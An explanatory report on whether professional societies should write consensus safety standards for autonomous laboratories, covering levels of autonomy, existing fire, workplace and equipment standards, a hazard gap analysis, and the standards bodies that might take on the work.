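# Consensus safety standards for autonomous laboratories written by professional societies

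## What autonomous laboratories and consensus standards are

In an autonomous laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results and automated equipment carries it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to find new compounds, improve reactions and engineer microbes, often overnight with nobody in the room. A consensus standard is a document that a balanced committee has approved under rules for openness, ballots, objections and appeals. Laboratories already follow consensus standards for older equipment such as fume hoods. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper by researchers based in China, suggests that professional societies, the membership bodies of scientists or engineers in a field, could develop consensus safety standards for autonomous laboratories. These standards would be voluntary unless a government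 made them binding.

### One experiment, from plan to next plan

The University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly run the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, including candidate battery materials. An experiment there starts with a target compound. The planner is the software, often an AI model, that proposes what a laboratory does next. The A-Lab's planner uses published data and machine learning to suggest up to five ways of making the target, according to Tobias and Wahab's review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (2025).

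Scheduling software then turns the recipe into steps for particular machines. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for the field, describes this layer as sequencing instruments, robots and calculations so that a long campaign of experiments can stop and restart. Robots prepare the starting powders and move them in small crucibles, and furnaces bake them. An X-ray diffractometer then records a pattern, which analysis software uses to identify the crystals that have formed. The planner uses that result to look for a better route, and the loop begins again.

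People are still involved in running autonomous laboratories. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the work halts when a rack jams or a sample spills after midnight. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. During the day, the staff refine the machines and decide what to look for.

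The analysis step deserves more suspicion than the robots do. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported dozens of new materials, and Tobias and Wahab put its success rate at 71 to 74 percent of targets. The team later had to correct the paper because of problems that can occur without any hardware fault. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, many of the compounds were ordered versions of phases that chemists already knew, the automated analysis of the diffraction data fell below what a human expert would accept, and one compound had leaked in from the training data.

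That was a scientific embarrassment and hurt nobody, but the same weakness can become a safety problem because the planner chooses its next step based on whatever the analysis reports. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an automated synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Mass spectrometry could not at first distinguish the two, so the system went on to the next reactions with incorrect information about what was in the vessel. The result was a useless mixture, but it might have been worse with other chemicals.

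### Automation, autonomy and the levels between

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) defines automation as any machine taking over actions from a person, and autonomy as automation that works with resilience and independence in a complex, open environment. A pipetting robot that repeats a fixed program all night is automation. It becomes part of an autonomous laboratory when software reads the results and changes what the robot does next. This does not require a modern AI model. Tobias and Wahab describe a 1988 system, with a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer, that measured a reaction's yield and then adjusted the reaction time or the amount of one reagent to increase the yield.

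Beal and Rogers divide the ground between manual work and full autonomy into six levels.

| Level | Name | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Almost nothing without a person | Essentially all the work |
| 1 | Investigator assistance | Narrow tasks such as pipetting | Set up each task and do the rest |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Fill in details of an outline plan and check for known problems | Choose the experiments and interpret them |
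| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Run several cycles of design, building and testing | Deal with anomalies and review each finished batch |
| 4 | High autonomy | Carry out all protocols and the routine analysis | Weigh results against the goals and adjust the plan |
| 5 | Machine investigator | Run the whole investigation | Set goals and receive results |

Level 3 is the important step because the loop closes there. Tobias and Wahab use nearly the same scale and treat Level 3 as the minimum for calling a laboratory self-driving. They assign Level 3 to a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, and Level 4 to the A-Lab and to Adam, an older system that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. They knew of no system at Level 5.

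Beal and Rogers adapted the scale from J3016, a document in which SAE International, an engineering society that also writes standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. They treated the investigator as the driver of the laboratory. The 2021 edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, is a 41-page "recommended practice" that consists mostly of vocabulary. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), a paper on that vocabulary, calls J3016 a de facto standard even though it imposes no requirements, because more and more legal frameworks apply it. A society can therefore have a good deal of influence by defining terms, before it sets any requirements.

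Laboratory researchers also took the term "operational design domain" from J3016. It means the stated set of conditions within which an autonomous system may operate. These might be certain roads and weather for a car, and would be materials, temperatures and quantities for a laboratory.

The SAE levels for driving apply to a particular driving system, not to the whole vehicle, though people often get this wrong. A laboratory can likewise have a Level 4 synthesis line next to a fully manual bench, so an inspector would learn very little from hearing the whole building called "Level 4". In laboratories, as in driving, a level measures how much of the deciding the machines do, not how dangerous the work is. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of some materials laboratories that use electrical pulses to heat samples past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. No person could step in at that speed, whatever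 the level. Protection has to come from the design of the process and from interlocks, which are devices or independent circuits that stop or prevent an action when a safety condition fails, whatever the planner commands.

Researchers also disagree about how to number levels of autonomy. In *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Fox and Martens (2026) place closed-loop operation at Level 4 and use Level 3 for remote operation in which people still direct the experiments. They add that a well-run Level 2 system may be worth more to a shared facility than a fragile Level 4 prototype. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a proposal for large shared facilities, puts the A-Lab at Level 5, while Tobias and Wahab put it at Level 4. A standard that mentions "Level 4" therefore has to name the scale or, better, describe the behavior the level refers to.

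### Where these laboratories stand in late 2026

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues judged that most self-driving laboratories in use were at the lower levels of autonomy. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (November 2026) lists the A-Lab, Adam and three others as examples of the few platforms at Level 4, and criticizes current designs for often assuming near-perfect automation.

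US national laboratories are automating quickly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) covers projects led by Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. The department expects the projects to produce safety practices, software, robot skills and data. Brookhaven's team is to compile a "verified failure atlas", which would be useful to anyone drafting a safety standard. Stiffler reported in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* (2026) that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory broke ground in October on an automated microbiology facility that researchers will be able to use for free.

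Universities tend to build autonomous laboratories for one line of research. The University of Nottingham's new laboratory, described in Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026), is for materials discovery. Companies have far more money. Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars, and Periodic Labs started with a $300 million seed round. However, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded efforts have published little peer-reviewed evidence of what their laboratories can do.

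A cloud laboratory runs experiments for outside users, who submit them remotely as code or instructions. The user may make every decision, in which case the laboratory is not autonomous, but an AI planner can take the user's place. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how a team from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to make protein without living cells. Over repeated rounds, the model designed experiments, interpreted the data and proposed new hypotheses. The cost per gram of protein fell 40 percent below the previous best, and the amount of protein per liter rose by 27 percent. At Ginkgo, scientists still usually design the experiments and AI translates the designs into instructions for the robots, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered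 robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

Some human oversight is deliberate and would remain even if the machines improved. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* favors keeping a supervisor at national facilities. It argues that full autonomy is an unacceptable operational risk there because many users run very different experiments and failures are expensive. Tobias and Wahab want people who understand an experiment to approve its plan and code before it runs, and to be responsible for its safety.

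### Guidelines, standards, codes and regulations

The kind of safety document determines who has to follow it, though laboratory staff often call every kind a "standard". A chemistry department at a private American university will encounter all the main kinds.

Its students may read *Safety in Academic Chemistry Laboratories*, a booklet from the American Chemical Society. The booklet is a guideline, which is published advice that need not go through a formal consensus process and usually sets no requirements that an inspector could check.

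The department's fume hoods probably follow Z9.5, the American consensus standard for laboratory ventilation. An engineer can check whether a laboratory meets the standard's requirements. This checking is called conformity assessment, whether the laboratory or an outsider does it. The standard has no legal force of its own. A university follows it because its engineers or insurer ask for it, or because a building contract requires it.

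The solvent cupboard comes under a fire code. A code is a set of requirements written so that a government or other authority can adopt it as binding. Many American states and cities have adopted the International Fire Code, which limits how much flammable liquid a laboratory may keep in one part of a building.

Regulation ranks above these and is binding because a public authority has issued it under law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written chemical hygiene plan. OSHA calls this rule its Laboratory Standard, even though it is a regulation. A regulator can also make a named edition of a voluntary standard binding by requiring compliance with it in a regulation, a step called incorporation by reference.

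The bodies are harder to categorize than the documents because some are of more than one kind. The American Chemical Society is a professional society. A standards developer, such as the International Code Council, which produces the fire code, writes standards under published procedures, with or without individual scientists as members. The American Society of Safety Professionals, which is responsible for Z9.5, and SAE are each both a professional society and a standards developer. OSHA is a regulator, the only kind of body here that can impose fines.

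### The two published calls

The technical paper *Safe-SDL* suggests, in two sentences near its end, that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, the American Physical Society and the American Chemical Society "could play important roles in developing consensus safety standards" for autonomous laboratories, each in its own domain. These standards would complement regulation and supply technical detail from people who know the field and have run the equipment. The reason for them, which recurs throughout the paper, is that ordinary laboratory safety assumes a person is present to notice danger, such as the early signs of a runaway reaction, and an autonomous laboratory may have no such person.

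The two-sentence proposal does not specify who would draft the standards, who would pay, what a laboratory would have to demonstrate or who would check. The kind of document is also somewhat unclear, since the proposal calls it a consensus standard but describes its contents as "guidance". It lists two societies for chemistry and one for physics but none for biology, although the paper discusses biological laboratories at length. Alongside the proposal, the paper suggests an international system for reporting incidents, with anonymity to protect trade secrets. Elsewhere, it urges laboratories to record near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

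In July 2025, Tobias and Wahab had recommended in one sentence that the Laboratory Safety Institute and the biosafety association ABSA publish guides to working safely with self-driving laboratories, including sample safety documents, hazard analyses and training materials. These would be guidelines in the sense above, and a small group of experts could write them without a ballot. This more modest request fits their view that supervising an autonomous machine that handles hazardous materials is a minor extension of traditional laboratory safety, and that machines, which do not get tired or distracted, could make laboratories safer overall.

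Both recommendations differ from the older campaign for technical standards that let instruments and software from different makers work together. In 2020, Beal and Rogers asked professional societies to press for funding for open standards of this kind, and some now exist, such as SiLA 2 for controlling laboratory devices. Full compliance with SiLA 2 would not by itself prevent a laboratory's planner from overheating a flask.

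## Deciding whether a new standard is needed and what it must cover

A society writing a safety standard for autonomous laboratories first has to find out what existing documents cover. Engineers do this with a gap analysis, in which they list the hazards, find the document that deals with each one, and note what it doesn't cover. Only these gaps belong in the new standard. If the society copies rules from a fire code, the two texts will diverge as each is revised, and a laboratory will end up with two different limits for the same solvent cupboard.

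This section uses as its example an imagined laboratory in one room at an American university. A mobile robot carries vials between benches, and a robot arm reaches into a fume hood to weigh and mix chemicals. A heated reactor in the same hood runs through the night. An AI planner reads each result and chooses the reagents, quantities and temperature for the next run. No one is in the room from evening to morning, but a graduate student is on call at home.

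Some laboratories already have this kind of equipment. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a University of Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where one arm serves a powder-dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate.

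### What the existing documents cover

The starting point for fire safety is the *Standard on Fire Protection for Laboratories Using Chemicals* (2024), known as NFPA 45, from the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards developer. It covers laboratories that handle chemicals rated 2 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, for health, flammability or instability hazards. It excludes pilot plants, and it exempts research laboratories that hold no more than 4 liters of ignitible liquid and less than 2.2 cubic meters of flammable gas. Teaching and health-care laboratories do not get this exemption. A compact autonomous platform that works with a few milliliters at a time may therefore be exempt.

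NFPA 45's provisions on explosion hazards depend on people and on a settled task. The standard treats a highly exothermic reaction in glass or an open vessel as an explosion hazard once it involves more than 10 grams of material. The same limit applies to compounds whose structure suggests danger but whose properties have not been established. Above these limits, the laboratory must add shielding and similar protection. The standard also covers any other explosion hazard "as determined by a qualified person". In the imagined laboratory, the planner sets the quantities. If it scales a nitration up from 8 grams to 12 overnight, the reaction exceeds the limit with no qualified person there to notice. A planner that searches for new compounds will also repeatedly trigger the rule on unestablished properties.

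OSHA describes its Laboratory Standard, the federal workplace rule at 29 CFR 1910.1450, as concerned "primarily with chemical health hazards as a result of chemical exposures". It is much more relevant to fumes that a student breathes on opening the lab door in the morning than to a robot that drives into a bench or a reactor that burns in an empty room.

Several international standards deal with the machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and IEC 61010 covers electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use. The robot standards come from factories and warehouses, where a machine usually does one known job for a long time. Wattoo and colleagues call self-driving laboratories "perennially in prototyping mode" and expect more programming errors there than in large manufacturing plants. A robot arm's task may change within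 days of an engineer assessing it. The drafting committee would also have to determine from the scope clauses whether an arm that students reprogram every week counts as an industrial robot, and which standard applies to a mobile robot that carries its own arm.

Equipment standards are also limited to one instrument at a time. A hotplate's software can cap its temperature, and a robot arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor. But as Wattoo and colleagues point out, such built-in limits cannot prevent problems between two devices, and the same arm may be unable to detect a second arm in its path.

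Z9.5, the ventilation standard, applies to the hood. ISO 35001, on managing biological risk, applies only if the laboratory handles biological agents. There is also plenty of advice on reactive chemistry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's 560-page *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* (2023) covers both intended and unintended exothermic reactions, but it is only a guideline.

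University instructions for unattended experiments are the closest match for the overnight reactor. Oklahoma State University calls for over-temperature cutoffs on heated oil baths, automatic shutoff devices wherever possible, and a way to contain toxic substances if the cooling water fails. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* adds pressure relief where pressure may build and a hood sash lowered as far as possible.

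All of that advice is also sound for a robot, within limits. Oklahoma State also asks for a sign on the door that describes the experiment in progress and gives the name and phone number of the person responsible. Caltech tells researchers to inform other laboratory members of the reaction. Both steps require someone to know in the evening what will be in the flask at three in the morning. The sash is also a problem because a robot arm that works through the front of the hood needs it open.

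### Collisions

The best first-hand evidence on collisions comes from the Hein Lab. Wattoo and colleagues report that the software-controlled glass door on the lab's dosing device has broken because a programmer left out the command to open it before the arm moved in. A researcher there also told them about driving the arm into nearby equipment.

RABIT is software that checks each command against a set of rules before a machine carries it out. One rule forbids an arm from entering a device with a closed door. To test RABIT, its developers asked a collaborator to play a naive programmer and put bugs into scripts, using a cheap replica of the laboratory. Of 16 harmful changes, RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the developers improved it, and 13 with a simulator running alongside. The developers warn against reading these figures as a detection rate for real laboratories.

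The misses are more useful to a standards committee than the score. Two arms from different makers collided because they had no common map of the bench, and when the team tried to build one, its positions were off by 3 centimeters on average. In another run, the arm failed to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without it because the gripper had no sensor to detect the failure. One arm skipped a move to a position it could not reach and reported no error, while the other maker's arm stops and raises an error in that situation. A laboratory that buys from both makers gets both behaviors, and a consensus standard could require one of them.

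RABIT does not account for people near the arm. Sensors could detect them, but the Berlinguette Lab, another laboratory at the same university, stopped using its safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions. If a rule required presence sensors without addressing false alarms, many laboratories would probably stop using them too.

Collisions can cause worse damage than broken glass. ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021) reports a fire at the online grocer Ocado after three robots ran into each other. No employees were hurt. The case shows little more than that a collision between robots can start a fire, because a warehouse grid full of robots is very different from a chemistry laboratory.

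### Fire, runaway reactions and toxic releases

If the temperature sensor slips out of the liquid in a reactor that is heating overnight, the controller reads a low temperature and keeps heating. Texas Tech University's *Safety Issues of Hotplate Heating Controls* describes a fire in a conventional laboratory that began with a faulty thermocouple. The oil bath overheated, its container broke and the oil ignited. Smoke set off the alarm in the hood and later the one in the room. The university also warns that some newer hotplates can heat up while switched off if liquid gets into the electronics, and it tells people to unplug hotplates they are not using. The planner in the imagined laboratory cannot take this precaution because it can send an "off" command but cannot unplug the hotplate.

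A runaway reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. *Safe-SDL* describes a planner that ordered a catalyst to be added all at once. A simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 degrees Celsius, the safety software rejected the command, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but gives no date, place or named reaction. The method also depends on knowing how much heat the reaction releases. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that for new reactions, the laboratory may have to use cautious assumptions about this heat until someone measures it.

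Mobile robots make any fire harder to deal with. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues note that fire detection systems in today's self-driving laboratories have no control over mobile robots, which carry flammable lithium batteries and may keep working until a person shuts them down. Sending every robot to a parking spot when the alarm sounds would not fully solve the problem, because ordinary detectors do not locate a fire in its early stage and a robot could drive through the flames on its way to park.

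The Liverpool team built a system that uses cameras and an AI model to look for fires, injured people and missing lab coats, and then moves the robots out of the way. In tests with data from the laboratory, it spotted possible hazards 88 percent of the time and made the right decision 95 percent of the time. This makes it helpful as an extra layer of protection, but not enough on its own.

NFPA 45 has chapters on fire alarms, extinguishing systems and laboratory operations, but the contents list of its 2024 edition has no chapter or section heading on robots, automation or software. The obvious omission is a connection between the fire alarm and all equipment that moves or heats.

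Running a laboratory around the clock creates a fire risk that builds slowly. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes a fire that destroyed a conventional laboratory in Western Australia. The fume cupboard was in continuous use, which left no time for scheduled maintenance. The fire-retarding coating on its rear panel wore away, and the panel ignited during an acid digestion. Autonomous laboratories put the same strain on their fume cupboards, because much of their appeal is that they can work all night.

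Toxic releases also happen in ordinary laboratories. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Incidents and Lessons Learned* includes a fluorine leak from a gas cabinet and a death from hydrogen fluoride. In the imagined laboratory, the arm might drop an open vial outside the hood, or the hood's fan might fail while the reactor keeps running. Nobody is there to smell or breathe the fumes until the student drives in at two in the morning to see what has gone wrong. Z9.5 covers how well the hood captures fumes, and OSHA's rule covers the student's exposure. Autonomous operation adds the question of how a person at home can tell whether the room is safe to enter.

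Stopping everything can also be unsafe. RABIT halts an experiment when it detects a violation, and Wattoo and colleagues point out that this could leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where a person might bump into it.

### Wrong materials, lost signals and harmful plans

A chemist who picks up the wrong bottle may notice that the powder is yellow when it should be white, but a robot identifies a bottle by its position in the rack or the code on its label. NFPA 45 has a section on labeling containers, but a correct label doesn't help if a person has put the vial in the wrong slot or the laboratory's digital inventory no longer matches its shelves.

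A vessel's contents can also differ from the record because the chemistry did not go as planned. In the *Safe-SDL* case where mass spectrometry could not distinguish a by-product from the target, the remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second, independent method. Unexpected products also occur when people do the work. The Analytical Scientist describes an unanticipated reaction at a research institution that produced triacetone triperoxide, a powerful explosive, and the emergency services had to set off a controlled explosion. A standard could require a laboratory to confirm what is in a vessel before any step that would be dangerous if the record were wrong, but requiring this before every step would bring most laboratories to a halt.

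Loss of a signal is hard to plan for because the right response varies. Suppose the planner runs on a remote server and the connection drops at midnight. The reactor holds its last temperature, the arm stops halfway to the hood, and the mobile robot waits in front of the exit. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the room unsafe. Cutting the power might be worse, because a reaction that produces its own heat needs stirring and cooling. *Safe-SDL* raises the related problem that the laboratory's real state can diverge from the planner's model of it while a command is being carried out.

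The university rules call for automatic shutoff if cooling water fails, which suits a single flask. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants wanted mechanisms to shut experiments down safely in abnormal conditions and people to oversee critical safety decisions. It does not define a safe shutdown for a room full of linked machines, and a standard would have to require each laboratory to define its own.

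A plan can be harmful even when every command is valid and the equipment works correctly. The planner may propose mixing two reagents that give off a toxic gas, or a temperature that is safe for one solvent but dangerous for its replacement. AI models frequently miss such hazards in tests, and existing documents rely on people to catch them beforehand. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the 2019 edition of NFPA 45 added a hazard analysis before the use of pressure-containing equipment. This works well when a chemist plans one experiment and then runs it. If the planner changes the conditions every hour, however, laboratory staff need to know which changes are small enough for the earlier analysis to still apply.

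The planner may also change. In their 2026 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to track versions of AI models and evaluate them as they would an instrument, rather than swap one for another "silently beneath a running workflow". Otherwise, a different planner may be running the reactor a month after a safety officer approved the original.

### The gap analysis as a table

| Hazard | What can happen | What is documented | Existing documents | What they leave open |
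|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The arm hits a door, the mobile robot or a person | Wattoo and colleagues: a broken door, an arm driven into equipment | ISO 10218, ISO 3691-4 | Machines from several makers sharing a space, with scripts that change weekly |
| Fire and runaway reaction | The reactor overheats at night and a robot drives into the fire | Texas Tech University: an oil-bath fire in a conventional laboratory | NFPA 45, IEC 61010, university rules for unattended work | Limits on what the planner may change overnight; a link from the alarm to the robots |
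| Toxic release | Fumes build up and the on-call student walks in | University of Wisconsin–Madison: a fluorine leak | OSHA's Laboratory Standard, Z9.5 | What the machines do when airflow fails; how a person outside knows whether to enter |
| Wrong or mislabelled material | The arm adds the wrong reagent, or the vessel holds an unexpected product | *Safe-SDL*: a by-product mistaken for the target | NFPA 45 on container labels | Checking the contents before a dangerous step |
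| Loss of network or sensor | The heater follows a false reading, or machines stop in an unsafe combination | Texas Tech University: a faulty thermocouple | IEC 61010, university rules for unattended work | A safe state for the whole room |
| Harmful plan | Valid commands add up to a dangerous reaction | *Safe-SDL*: one blocked command, with no date or place | Hazard analyses that people carry out before work starts | Which changes need a new analysis; who approves a new planner |

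A new standard can therefore leave out fume hood construction, solvent storage and hotplate wiring. It needs to cover the hazards that arise when software changes the work, when machines interact, and when nobody is in the room.

### How good the accident record is

The documented cases vary widely in quality. Wattoo and colleagues worked with the laboratory where the door broke, and anyone can ask that laboratory about it. The Texas Tech and Western Australian fires have official accounts, but both happened in conventional laboratories, so they are good evidence about thermocouples and fume cupboards but provide no evidence about AI planners. The by-product case in *Safe-SDL* is second-hand, although the paper gives references for it.

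*Safe-SDL* also lists four kinds of incident that it attributes to "documented SDL deployments": reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions caused by incomplete maps or blocked sensors, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol that weakened biological containment. It gives no laboratory, date or reference for any of them.

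All four are plausible, and sourced cases exist for collisions and for misidentified materials. A committee can reasonably use the list as a prompt when it draws up its own list of hazards, but should not cite it as evidence that such accidents are common, or even that they have happened. The first item, in which an AI's recommendation overwhelms a real cooling system, would be the best single argument for a new standard if it were true. Anyone who uses it needs a source, because an opponent on the committee will ask for one.

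Having few accident records does not mean that accidents are rare. Wattoo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories and had no baseline figures for comparison. The data needed to understand the hazards of conventional academic laboratories are also lacking, according to Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer*. The Analytical Scientist says that companies and institutions often keep what they know about unintended reactions in internal silos, where even their own staff struggle to find it.

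Before drafting anything, a society could improve on this by asking its members for repair bills and equipment logs. Autonomous laboratories are well placed to provide them because software controls their machines. The Hein Lab recorded three months of commands to its equipment, and Wattoo and colleagues used that record to work out some of their safety rules.

### Why interoperability standards do not fill the gaps

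Most current work on standards for autonomous laboratories is about making machines work together. OPC UA LADS, like SiLA 2, connects software to instruments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a program on modular laboratories, and NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* sets out four areas: handling samples, controlling instruments, managing data, and connecting algorithms. A workshop in August 2026 set out to draft a guide for instrument makers. NIST's *Towards a Best Practice Guide for Designing Equipment for Autonomous Materials R&D* lists its objectives as a common vocabulary, levels of hardware interaction, and a review of existing interface standards, but does not list safety.

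Such standards can make sure that the instruction "heat to 180 degrees" reaches the right heater in the right units, but not that 180 degrees is safe for that flask.

Safety rules may still depend on this work. Software cannot check that a device's door is open unless the device can report it. At the Hein Lab, a researcher needed about three hours to enter descriptions of the equipment into RABIT by hand, and the team spent another four hours finding mistakes, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. Instruments that supplied their own descriptions in a standard format would remove much of that labor and some of the mistakes. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that most instruments still come without a standard control interface. A safety standard that required one would exclude much of the equipment in use. It would be better to require the result, such as a heater that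 stops, and let an older laboratory achieve it with a simple independent circuit.

The sample holder is a good place to combine the two kinds of work. NIST compares its planned holder standard to USB-C and wants it to describe details such as the sample's form, temperature and atmosphere. A field for hazards would fit well alongside these, and requesting it would be much easier while the format is still a draft.

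Interoperability also creates new risks, because a fault or a break-in can spread further once any planner can drive any instrument. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that liability questions arise as soon as an AI agent at one institution operates an instrument at another.

### Starting now or waiting

There is a reasonable case for waiting to write a standard. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, observe that existing laboratories are limited by their hardware and software or run conservatively to reduce risk, and that few are relevant to industry. Equipment changes quickly, so detailed requirements could be out of date before voting on them ends. A standard would also burden some laboratories more than others. Canty and colleagues expect a large central facility to find certification easier in some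 ways, while a small laboratory might struggle to afford the engineering controls. They add that researchers may find a central facility's standards limiting.

Those who would rather wait can also point out that existing documents can be amended. NFPA 45 widened its coverage of health-care laboratories in 2024. The appendix of recommendations in OSHA's rule now includes lessons from the US Chemical Safety Board's study of an explosion at Texas Tech. Amending a document that fire marshals and safety officers already use is much easier than persuading them to read a new one.

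Amending an existing standard is slow, though. The last four main editions of NFPA 45 are dated 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024, so at that pace the next would arrive in 2028 or 2029. References between standards lag further. The 2024 edition of NFPA 45, for example, cites the 2012 edition of Z9.5. A fire standard is also an odd place for rules about mislabelled vials or new versions of a planner.

The argument that the field is too small has also weakened. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues now count industry as a primary actor, with well-funded companies building robotic discovery laboratories faster than public programs can. A further reason to act early, according to *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), is that safety becomes more pressing as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

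Supporters of early action usually say that adding safety features later costs more. This is likely, since an interlock is cheap to include in a design but expensive to install in a working laboratory, which has to shut down for the work. The closest evidence is about software, where Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe fitting new control drivers to old instruments as labor intensive. A society that wants to rely on the cost argument should get quotations for both cases from a few equipment makers.

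They also warn that one bad accident could bring hasty rules. In December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing up a chemical that ignites in air when the syringe came apart. She died of her burns 18 days later. Buntz (2026) reports in *The price of a lab accident* that the accident led to the first American criminal case over an academic laboratory accident and cost the University of California system more than $24.5 million. The consequences for that institution were heavy, but they are not evidence of bad rules, and the Texas Tech explosion led to careful recommendations. The fear of hasty rules is reasonable, but it should carry less weight than the gaps in the table.

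Professional societies would do better to start now and keep the first edition narrow. It can cover requirements that will apply whatever equipment a laboratory buys: a written limit on what the planner may change without a person's approval, a safe state for the whole room, a way for the on-call person to know whether to go in, and a record of near misses. Robot speeds, separation distances and detection rates can wait until there are data to set them. Requirements for linking fire alarms to robots should go to the NFPA 45 committee as a proposed amendment.

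The first edition should apply where software chooses the next experiment and a machine carries it out with hazardous chemicals. It could define "hazardous" using NFPA 45's hazard ratings, which laboratories already know. It should not adopt NFPA 45's 4-liter exemption, because even a small platform can injure the person who opens its door.

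## Choosing which body writes the standard and in what form

As of December 2026, no known consensus standard covers the safety of an autonomous laboratory as a whole. The project lists of IEEE, ISO and IEC, three of the largest standards developers, contain plenty of related work, as does China's public platform for association standards. Most of it covers how machines exchange instructions or how to design a building. A society that writes the narrow first edition will therefore not duplicate existing work. It still has to decide which body will be responsible for the document and whether to publish a guideline, a full standard or something in between.

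### What exists and what is under way

The closest published safety standard is Part 2-081 of IEC 61010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's family of standards on electrical laboratory equipment. The 2019 edition (IEC, 2019) applies to automatic and semi-automatic equipment that carries out all or part of a process without manual intervention. It covers systems as well as single instruments, so some of the linked machines in the imagined university laboratory could fall under it. However, a nitration too large for its flask is not a fault in the electrical equipment. IEC has been working on a fourth edition since 2025, so outsiders can ask for improvements such as door sensors that software can read.

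The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee on laboratory design in 2021, with a Chinese secretariat and a working group on "smart" laboratories. Its draft standard on smart laboratories, ISO 25753, went to a committee ballot in April 2026, according to ISO's project record. The proposal, on BSI's page *ISO/NP 25753 Laboratory design — Smart laboratory design*, mentions robotics, digital twins and AI, and describes the lack of design standards as a bottleneck to building such laboratories. But the draft applies to design and construction, and a more general document from the same committee excludes safe working practices and users' operational requirements, according to its abstract.

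That exclusion may be a response to earlier resistance. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, explains in *New ISO/TC 336, Laboratory Design* why it could not support the new committee. The plan at the time covered the operation of laboratories as well as their construction, and Germany already has detailed rules on working safely with hazardous and biological substances. Germany joined as a voting member anyway, and DIN's *Laboratory design* project page shows a German committee following ISO 25753. An international standard on how people work in autonomous laboratories is likely to meet the same objection.

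The laboratory design committee also has weak links to robotics experts. ISO's list of the committee's liaisons includes committees on laboratory furniture, cleanrooms, and milk and milk products, but none on robotics or AI. Other committees are responsible for robot safety. One proposed standard, ISO 26058-1, would cover mobile robots in industrial environments that are closed to the public, according to MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology. It is unclear whether a university chemistry laboratory would count as an industrial environment.

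IEEE, an engineering society that also develops standards, has the most projects in this area. The project most closely related to safety is P3466, on high-throughput laboratory automation, which IEEE approved as a project in March 2024. Its stated objective is to reduce risks in experiments, mainly by making them more efficient and reliable. The plan includes requirements for equipment, network security and "functional security". It defines high throughput as 200 devices every eight hours, which would probably exclude the imagined laboratory.

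IEEE approved three more projects in the first half of 2026. One covers the capabilities of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) for materials research, and another sets out a reference architecture for what IEEE calls scientific intelligence systems. The third, *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems*, covers connecting AI agents to one another and to laboratory equipment. All three could affect how a planner communicates with a reactor, but none has laboratory safety as its stated subject.

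China is the most active country. Associations there can issue "group standards", which are separate from the government's national standards. The most detailed one for autonomous laboratories is *Intelligence Scientific Experiment Protocol* (2025), a draft from Shanghai's AI industry association, SAIAS. It defines a common format for describing an experiment, so that software can check the description and send commands to instruments from different makers. The scope of IEEE's interoperability project closely resembles the draft's and also pairs AI agents with "intelligent wet-lab equipment", so the two may have a common origin.

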